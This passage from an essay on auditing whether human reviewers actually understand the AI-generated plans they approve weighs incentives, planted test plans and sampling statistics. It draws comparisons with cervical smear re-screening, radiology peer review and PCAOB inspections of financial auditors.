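An alternative to auditing is to give the same plan to two reviewers and reward them for agreeing, but two reviewers who approve everything will also agree perfectly. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, analysed a similar idea for students who grade each other's work. They showed mathematically that comparing graders can make matters worse, because graders can agree without effort, for example by judging only an essay's length. Checking some of the grades against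 a teacher's and ignoring agreement between students gives a good incentive with fewer checks.

### When control backfires

Audits can also discourage people who would have read the plans anyway. In Falk and Kosfeld's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), one player chose how much to give up for another's benefit, and the other player could either require a minimum amount or trust them to choose. Most people gave less when a minimum was required, apparently because they took the requirement as a sign of distrust.

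*The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* (Flory, Leibbrandt and List, 2016) also starts from the premise that monitoring and strict punishment can reduce productivity and harm morale, and looks at wage contracts as an alternative. The call-centre employees' reactions to monitoring depended partly on how they felt their employer treated them.

A small loss of goodwill among careful reviewers could cancel a large improvement in a careless one. Suppose each of the ten reviewers approves 200 plans. One skims half of theirs without understanding them, which makes 100 failures, and the other nine fail to understand 2% of theirs, which makes 36. If audits halve the first reviewer's failures, they prevent 50. But if the other nine feel insulted and their failure rate rises to 5%, that adds 54.

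An audit seems less insulting than the control in Falk and Kosfeld's game, because approvals are drawn at random and no reviewer is singled out as untrustworthy. Many professionals accept routine checks of their work without resentment. But if a company chooses approvals mostly on suspicion, or its auditors treat the meeting as an interrogation, reviewers could well put in less effort, as players did in the game.

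### Shirking, overload and inability

Deterrence can only help reviewers who could have understood the plan but chose not to make the effort. Suppose a reviewer has 50 hours a quarter for 200 plans that take 30 minutes each. They can properly read at most 100. If they skim the rest, they have a 92% chance of failing at least one of six audits, the same as a lazy reviewer who has enough time but skims half the plans. A harsher penalty wouldn't add working hours to the first reviewer's quarter, though it might make them work unpaid evenings or reject more plans unread.

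The prospect of an audit also doesn't give reviewers knowledge they lack, such as what a database lock is. It may even do harm if it makes them hide what they don't know instead of asking a colleague.

Similarly, the audited villages in Olken's study might have built better roads because they hired more skilled builders, not because they stole less. To test this, Olken looked at features that depend on skill but cost little, such as the slope of the road and the shape of the rocks. Accounting for these didn't change the results, so he concluded that the audits had reduced theft.

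Auditors could adapt this test to reviewers by asking some questions that anyone who reads the plan can answer, such as which step deletes the old database, and others that take expertise, such as why a lock at that step could stop customers from logging in. If only answers to the first kind improve after the audits begin, the audits have probably made people read more without making them more capable. If neither kind improves, the company should look at the workload before it considers stronger consequences.

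### Are blameless audits enough?

Bodkin and colleagues want audits to have no effect on discipline or performance reviews. Yet they expect people to understand their work better because audits make the organisation more accountable, and they write that audits provide "strong incentives to ensure adequate understanding of research output". These positions are compatible only if people care enough about an audit's other consequences.

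The prospect of an audit may make a research team read the work it approves, because a failed audit pauses every release that depends on that work. Suppose a team of five would lose two weeks each to the pause, or 400 hours in total. If the team has a 10% chance of an audit and auditors recognise 70% of failures, it would lose 28 hours on average by not understanding the work. That would justify up to 28 hours of study, but a large project built by AI agents could easily need more.

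The true cost of a pause could be much lower, because people can work on something else, or much higher if a competitor releases first. The whole unit can also lose its authority to release anything after repeated failures. Overall, a team seems to have a real incentive, though not an obviously strong one.

The prospect of an audit is a weaker incentive for a reviewer who approves other people's plans. If an audit leads the company to pause a plan, the person who asked for the plan loses time, but the reviewer doesn't. A failing grade might lead to six more audits, each with an hour's meeting, plus perhaps two hours of conversation and corrections. That totals 8 hours, well short of the 20 needed at a 3% audit rate. Since these are paid working hours, some reviewers won't mind them. For 8 hours to be enough, the company would have to audit about 7.4% of approvals, which means 149 audits and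 446 hours a quarter.

Concern for their reputation could make reviewers read even when formal penalties are unlikely. The Indonesian officials faced little risk of prosecution, but they had to hear the findings read out in front of their neighbours. Ten reviewers who work together will soon know who failed, and most people badly want to avoid looking careless to colleagues they respect. But relying on embarrassment can lead a process meant to be blameless to blame people, and any step the company takes to keep names private weakens the incentive.

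The company can't count on colleagues to check whether reviewers read the plans, either. Olken also tried sending hundreds of villagers invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending. Attendance rose by about 40%, but overall missing spending hardly changed. The invitations reduced missing wages, perhaps because workers had a personal interest in getting paid, but they didn't reduce missing materials. Colleagues probably won't check each other's reading either if they gain nothing from it.

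Ordinary punishment would give reviewers a stronger incentive to read, but people who fear for their jobs will bluff more and admit less, so auditors will recognise fewer failures. Suppose punishment doubles the consequence of a recognised failure from 20 hours to 40, but sensitivity falls from 70% to 50%. The expected consequence of an audited failure still rises, from 14 hours to 20, so punishment is the better choice if only deterrence matters. But the company would learn less about confusing screens and impossible workloads, because reviewers have little reason to mention them if doing so sounds like an excuse.

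Rewards avoid this problem, but the better they work, the more of them have to be given, whereas a threat that works rarely has to be carried out. A reward worth 20 hours for every passed audit gives about the same incentive as a consequence worth 20 hours for a failed one. If reviewers pass 57 of 60 audits, however, the rewards add up to 1,140 hours, more than the reviewing itself takes.

Planted plans would be a better way to raise the chance of detection than more audits. Suppose each reviewer gets six a quarter, and reviewers who skim approve 90% of them while those who read carefully approve 30%. If approving one has the same consequence as failing an audit, that consequence needs to be worth about 11 hours instead of 20. Doubling the number of audits would lower this to 10 hours, but it would take another 180 hours a quarter, while the planted plans would take between 42 and 150.

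The company can also use consequences that protect the plans without punishing anyone, as long as it announces them beforehand. For example, after a reviewer fails two audits, someone else could check their approvals until they pass six audits in a row, as suggested earlier. Most professionals would dislike losing the right to decide alone, even with their pay and grade unchanged. That is probably enough for the many reviewers who already want to do the job properly. It wouldn't much deter someone determined to approve everything unread, but that person would fail about four of the quarter's six audits on average and should soon stop approving plans anyway.

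### Measuring deterrence in one company

Bodkin and colleagues would ask participants in their pilot whether and how the audits had changed their behaviour. That is worth doing, but people who skimmed plans before the audits have little reason to admit it. The pilot also has no binding restrictions on releases, so it can't show how people behave when a failed audit stops a release.

A company could instead start by auditing approvals from before it announced the audits, and compare them with later ones, but this would need a large sample. If the announcement halved the failure rate from 20% to 10%, auditing 59 approvals from before it and 59 from after would have about a one in three chance of showing a statistically significant difference. For an 80% chance, the company would need to audit about 200 from each period, which would take 1,200 hours in total. Even then, a new version of the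 AI system or a quieter quarter could explain the change.

A large company could get better evidence by announcing audits to randomly chosen departments and not yet to others. Olken randomised audits by subdistrict rather than by village because officials in neighbouring villages talk to each other. Randomising by department rather than by reviewer has the same advantage. He also had engineers, not the government's auditors, measure the results in all villages. Here, the company could use planted plans to measure results in all departments. If departments that expect audits catch more of the planted faults than the others, without also rejecting more sound plans, the prospect of an audit is probably making reviewers read.

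## What professions that re-check a sample of approvals have found

Nobody has yet run comprehension audits long enough to show what they achieve, but other professions have re-checked samples of decisions for decades. American laboratories re-read some of the cervical smears their staff passed as normal, radiologists score each other's past readings, and the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, inspects some of the work of financial auditors. These schemes mostly check whether a decision was right or properly supported, not whether the reviewer understood the case.

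### Re-reading one smear in ten

A cervical smear is a sample of cells that a laboratory worker called a cytotechnologist examines for signs of cancer or the changes that precede it. Most smears are normal, so the usual decision is a kind of approval. US federal rules require each laboratory to have a qualified person re-read at least 10% of the smears its staff have read as negative. The laboratory must select these smears at random from its whole caseload and include some from patients at higher risk. The people who first read the smears shouldn't know which ones a colleague will re-read.

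According to PathologyOutlines, an online reference for pathologists, laboratories re-read the sample of negative smears before they release the results, so finding a missed abnormality still helps the patient. This adds about one reading for every ten negative smears. These readings count towards a limit of 100 slides per person per day, so someone who re-reads ten slides can read at most 90 new ones. New York State's standard, published by the Wadsworth Center (2016), applies the 10% to each cytotechnologist separately, so everyone's work is sampled.

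A 10% sample is still unlikely to include the worst mistakes, because they are rare. *Risk factors of cervical cancer after a negative cytological diagnosis* covers 2.36 million smears that Poland's screening programme collected in 2010–2012. Doctors diagnosed invasive cancer within three years of a normal result in 399 cases, about one for every 5,900 smears. Each laboratory read an average of 9,724 slides a year, so a 10% sample of one year's slides would have about a 15% chance of including at least one of these smears. If a laboratory had four times as many such cases, the chance would be 48%.

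The second reader must also see that something is wrong. *Poor Cervical Cancer Screening Attendance and False Negatives* reports a review of 61 negative smears from women who later developed cervical cancer. Two were unusable, and 16 of the other 59 (27%) looked abnormal on review. The rest may have contained no abnormal cells, or the reviewers may have missed them too. If reviewers in Poland also found 27% of such smears abnormal, the yearly sample would have only about a 4% chance of exposing a miss in an average laboratory, and 16% in the one with four times as many cases.

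Less serious misses are more common, but it is still hard to identify a poor cytotechnologist from them. Suppose a cytotechnologist passes 5,000 smears a year as negative, and a colleague re-reads 500 of them and recognises 70% of the misses. For every 1,000 smears passed, a good cytotechnologist misses one abnormality and a poor one misses four. The colleague will find at least one miss by the poor cytotechnologist 75% of the time, but will also find at least one by the good cytotechnologist 30% of the time. If the laboratory waits for two misses before it acts, it catches the poor cytotechnologist 41% of the time and wrongly suspects the good one 5% of the time.

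Those 500 re-readings are about twenty times as many checks as a reviewer in the running example gets in a year. The difficulty in cytology is that misses are rare. Comprehension failures may be far more common, so audits may need fewer checks to detect them. Disasters, however, are as rare as misses in cytology. In the running example, reviewers approve about two seriously faulty plans a quarter without understanding them, which is one in 1,000 approvals, the same as the good cytotechnologist's miss rate.

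### A quick look at every smear

British laboratories chose "rapid re-screening", which *Technological advances*, a history of the Welsh screening programme, describes as looking at every negative or inadequate slide again for 60 seconds. The method was first proposed for routine quality control in 1995. Its supporters preferred it to re-reading 10% of slides at normal speed because research had found it at least as good at preventing missed abnormalities. When the Welsh programme began in 1999, every laboratory in Wales used some form of rapid review, as did 96% of those in England.

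A quick look at every slide can find more misses than a careful re-reading of a sample. Re-reading one slide in ten can find at most a tenth of the misses, however good the second reader is, so a quick look at every slide finds more if it catches over a tenth of them. The quick look may take longer in total. If it takes one minute per slide and a full reading takes about five, looking quickly at every slide takes twice as long as re-reading the 10% sample, and it finds more misses per hour if it catches more than a fifth of them.

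*Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* describes how a Montreal laboratory used quick looks to measure how well its staff read smears. Before each smear's full reading, one of up to 15 cytotechnologists glanced at it for 45 to 90 seconds. If the smear looked abnormal at a glance but passed the full reading, the full reader might have missed something. The laboratory checked 51,792 smears this way over 16 months, which took roughly 650 to 1,300 hours at those speeds. It left out high-risk patients because a pathologist reviewed all of their smears anyway. A company could likewise give every irreversible plan a second review and leave those plans out of the quick checks.

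This is another reason to use a quick second reading rather than a deep audit to catch faults in AI plans. But a colleague who glances at a plan doesn't learn whether the first reviewer understood it.

At least two of the Welsh laboratories also tested their second readers by slipping slides they knew to be abnormal into the pile for rapid review. A company could test its auditors in a similar way. Now and then, a colleague who has deliberately only skimmed a plan could sit an audit on it, without the auditor knowing. If the colleague passes, the auditor's questions are too easy.

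### Tests, look-backs and decoys

American cytotechnologists also take a test on ten slides with known answers. Anyone who scores below 90% must take another test. If they fail again, the laboratory must retrain them and, until they score at least 90% on a 20-slide test, have someone re-examine all the cervical smears they read. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a laboratory that doesn't enforce these rules can lose its permission to test cervical smears and its payments for those tests from the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid.

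As with failed audits, waiting for a second failure protects competent people from failing through bad luck. If every slide counts equally, someone who judges 90% of slides correctly will fail a ten-slide test 26% of the time, but will fail two in a row only 7% of the time. Someone who judges 70% correctly will fail two in a row 72% of the time. A company that uses planted plans could adopt a similar rule. However, the cytotechnologists know they are being tested, so their scores measure how well they can read smears rather than how carefully they read them in routine work.

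A laboratory that finds a new serious abnormality must also re-examine the patient's negative smears from the previous five years. These smears are much more likely than random ones to contain a missed abnormality, but a reader who knows about the later diagnosis may be suspicious of cells that would otherwise look harmless.

Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski (2023), in *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, dealt with this by adding two other slides as decoys for each negative smear from a woman who later had cancer. Three pathologists with 30 years' experience read the whole set independently, and a result counted when at least two agreed.

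After a plan goes wrong, a company could use decoys by giving an auditor who hasn't heard about the accident three plans that the same reviewer approved that week, including the one that failed. This would take 9 hours instead of 3, but it would be fairer to the reviewer. It only works if the reviewer doesn't mention the accident and still remembers the plans, whereas a slide looks much the same after five years.

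### Radiologists who score their colleagues

Radiologists often look at a patient's old scans when they read a new one. RADPEER, a programme run by the American College of Radiology, asks them to score their colleague's reading of the old scan as they do so. Scoring adds little work, and they need to score only a small share of past readings. But these readings aren't a random sample, because they come only from patients who returned for another scan.

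The original scale had four points, and a 2016 revision cut it to three. *Prevalence, features, and explanations of missed and misinterpreted pancreatic cancer on imaging* gives the current scores as 1 for agreement, 2 for an understandable miss, and 3 for a case the first radiologist should have got right. Whether a miss scores 2 or 3 depends on what the scorer thinks a competent colleague would have seen. Auditors make a similar judgment when they decide how much a careful reviewer could have understood in 30 minutes.

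Peers seldom disagree in these programmes. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* reports a pilot in which they disagreed with 0.7% of readings, compared with 2.9% to 4.4% in earlier RADPEER studies. Most of the gap came from the mildest kind of disagreement, which made up 0.1% of readings in the pilot and 1.4% to 3.6% elsewhere. The mix of scans may explain some of this, because the pilot included no CT or MRI scans and many mammograms, ultrasound scans and plain X-rays, for which mild disagreements are less common. Scorers' habits may also matter, since individual radiologists at one institution recorded the mildest disagreement at rates ranging from 0% to 7.3%.

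Supervisors who check trainees' work disagree with it much more often. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, consultants disagreed with 144 of 993 reports on urgent CT and MRI scans (14.5%), and 18 of the disagreements (1.8% of the reports) were major. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* gives a similar overall rate of 14% for 1,250 CT scans.

Peers probably go somewhat easy on each other, because someone who gives a colleague a bad score has to keep working with that colleague, who may score them next. But the comparison can't show how much, since trainees presumably make more mistakes than qualified radiologists and urgent CT and MRI scans may be harder to read. A better test would have outsiders score the same scans without seeing the colleagues' scores.

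The range from 0% to 7.3% matters for comprehension audits because a similar spread among auditors could hide a 5% failure rate or make one appear where none exists. A company would struggle to notice such a spread from its quarterly results. Suppose two auditors each do 30 random audits and give four failing grades between them. Even if the auditors are equally strict and their reviewers equally good, all four will come from the same auditor about 11% of the time. Having both auditors grade the same recordings would reveal a difference in strictness much sooner.

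Some radiology departments have moved from scoring to "peer learning", in which colleagues discuss instructive mistakes without grading anyone. This should make people more willing to report a miss. These discussions can't replace a random sample, because people pick the cases they find interesting. But a company could hold an ungraded monthly discussion of a few plans in addition to its random audits.

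Such discussions would benefit from a distinction used in the pancreatic cancer study, whose reviewers separated abnormalities that the first radiologist hadn't seen from those the radiologist had seen but misinterpreted. They also had categories for technical limitations of the scan and for poor communication or follow-up. With AI plans, a reviewer who never noticed that a plan deletes the old database may need more time or a clearer screen, while one who noticed but thought the deletion was harmless needs to learn more about databases. A comprehension auditor can ask the reviewer what went wrong, while people who re-read a scan must infer it from the images and the report.

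### Inspections of financial auditors

Of the three schemes, PCAOB inspections are the most like a comprehension audit. A financial auditor approves a company's accounts, and a PCAOB inspector later judges whether the auditor had gathered enough evidence to justify the approval. The inspector can find the approval deficient even if the accounts were correct, just as a comprehension audit can find that a reviewer approved a good plan without understanding it.

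The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. In 2025, it reviewed 64 audits at each of the Big Four firms. It chose 48 because of their risk and 12 at random. The other four went to a team that looks into current concerns, such as audit work outsourced to offshore centres. Inspectors read only part of each audit, usually the most complex or risky areas.

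PCAOB inspections are expensive even though the inspectors read so little. Inspections employ the vast majority of the board's staff, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026).

As an earlier section reported, the share of inspected Big Four audits with serious deficiencies fell from 26% in 2023 to 8% in 2025. The share of audits that inspectors picked at random hardly changed over that period, so more random selection can't explain the fall. The table adds up the four firms' figures for each year's selection method, which come from PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026), *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) and *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026).

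| Year | Audits chosen for risk | Deficient | Other audits (random or special team) | Deficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 171 | 47 (27%) | 59 | 12 (20%) |
| 2024 | 192 | 45 (23%) | 63 | 5 (8%) |
| 2025 | 192 | 19 (10%) | 64 | 1 (2%) |

The rate fell in both groups, and chance alone would very rarely produce a drop from 12 in 59 to one in 64. The inspectors' judgment of risk also seems useful, since over the three years they found deficiencies in 20% of the audits they chose for risk and about 10% of the others.

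The random sample is small, though. At most one of the 48 randomly selected audits in 2025 was deficient, which is still compatible with a true deficiency rate of nearly 10%. Each firm also contributed 12 of these audits, regardless of how many clients it had.

### Did inspection make the audits better?

The firms say they have improved. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, and Thomson Reuters reports that the firm attributes its latest result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. According to Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Spotlight on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), PCAOB staff suggested several possible reasons for the smaller improvement in 2024, including more face-to-face work, better training and closer supervision.

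The CLS Blue Sky Blog post suggests instead that results improved because the regulator became more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of its board members, cut its budget and required it to cut staff. The board gave the previous year's four reports the same date but dated the new ones over nine weeks. The post suggests that the board may have removed some findings after firms objected. It also puts the chance that luck explains the Big Four's improvement from 2024 to 2025 at 1 in 14,000, a figure that an AI model calculated and the writer checked.

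That figure rules out luck, but the fall could still come from either better audits or more lenient inspections. The post calls its own explanation speculative, because the law keeps the relevant discussions confidential. The rate fell among audits not chosen for risk, which is some evidence that the PCAOB didn't just pick easier cases. But lenient grading would lower the rate in both groups, so it remains a possible explanation.

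Earlier results also make it hard to credit inspection with steady progress. The Big Four's deficiency rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 16% in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), and reached 26% in 2022, even though inspectors visited these firms every year. Across all inspected firms, the rate rose from 29% in 2020 to 46% in 2023 and then fell to 39% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025). The audits might have been even worse without inspection. Testing this would require comparing inspected firms with similar uninspected ones, but deficiency rates exist only for inspected audits.

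Regulators in other countries have seen similar swings. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that, in a survey of audit regulators around the world, the share of inspected audits with at least one finding fell from 47% in 2014 to 26% in 2022, then rose to 35% in 2025.

A company that audits comprehension will face the same doubt if its failure rate falls from 10% to 3%. The reviewers may be reading more carefully, or the auditors may have tired of arguing with colleagues and begun to pass borderline cases. The company could check by keeping some recordings from the first quarter and mixing them with new ones for a second auditor to grade. If old recordings that failed the first time now pass, the grading has changed. Ten recordings would take about 20 hours, and it would help to include several borderline cases, because any auditor would grade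 the clear ones the same way.

The inspections also give a rough idea of how often a poorly supported approval hides a real error. In 2024 and 2025, inspectors found 70 deficient Big Four audits, and in three of them the client corrected or restated its accounts in connection with the inspection. That is about 4%, not far from the invented figure of 2% for the share of misunderstood plans that contain a serious fault. The true share may be higher, because inspectors have no direct access to the client's books and often can't tell whether the accounts are wrong.

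The PCAOB is now reconsidering its inspection method. In August 2026, it published discussion materials on an approach that draws more on firms' quality control, the systems a firm uses to keep its audits sound (PCAOB, 2026). The equivalent for AI plans would be to look at reviewers' workloads, training and approval screens. That makes sense when many failures have the same cause, but a company would still need some random audits to find out whether people follow its rules, however good the rules are.

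### Wrong decisions and decisions nobody understood

Failure rates vary so much between these professions that a company can't use any of them to predict how often its own reviewers will fail. For each rate, the table shows how many random checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, if the checker recognises every failure.

| What the check found | Rate | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
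| Invasive cancer within three years of a normal smear, Poland | 1 in 5,900 | about 17,700 |
| Disagreement between peers, radiology pilot | 0.7% | 427 |
| Disagreement between peers, highest earlier RADPEER study | 4.4% | 67 |
| Serious deficiencies, Big Four audits, 2025 | 7.8% | 37 |
| Consultants' disagreement with trainees' urgent scan reports | 14.5% | 20 |
| Serious deficiencies, audits by the firm BDO, 2025 | 34% | 8 |

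Even within one profession, the rate of faults found depends on whose work the inspectors choose. The PCAOB found faults in 66% of the brokerage-firm audits it inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

When someone checks a decision, the right answer may eventually become known. A biopsy can show whether a patient had cancer, and a company's books can show whether its accounts were wrong. No later event reveals what a reviewer understood when approving a plan. Even when the right answer can be learned later, as with cervical smears, experts who re-read them make many mistakes. *False Negative Results in Cervical Cancer Screening*, a review of earlier research, puts the share of abnormalities that smear tests detect at about 30% to 87% and notes that readings of the same smear sometimes differ. Oral audits of comprehension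 are unlikely to be more reliable than the best of these readings.

A second reader can also re-check a slide without meeting the person who read it first. This makes the check much quicker, and the first reader can't prepare for it or bluff. Comprehension audits have none of these advantages because the auditor has to question the reviewer.

Deep audits can catch people who are right by luck. Someone who passed every smear without reading it would be right about all the normal ones, which are the great majority. Similarly, if 2% of AI plans contain a serious fault, a reviewer who approves every plan unread makes the wrong decision only 2% of the time. Re-checking six of that reviewer's decisions would have an 11% chance of finding a bad one, even if the second reader never missed a fault, but six deep audits would almost certainly show that the reviewer hadn't read the plans.
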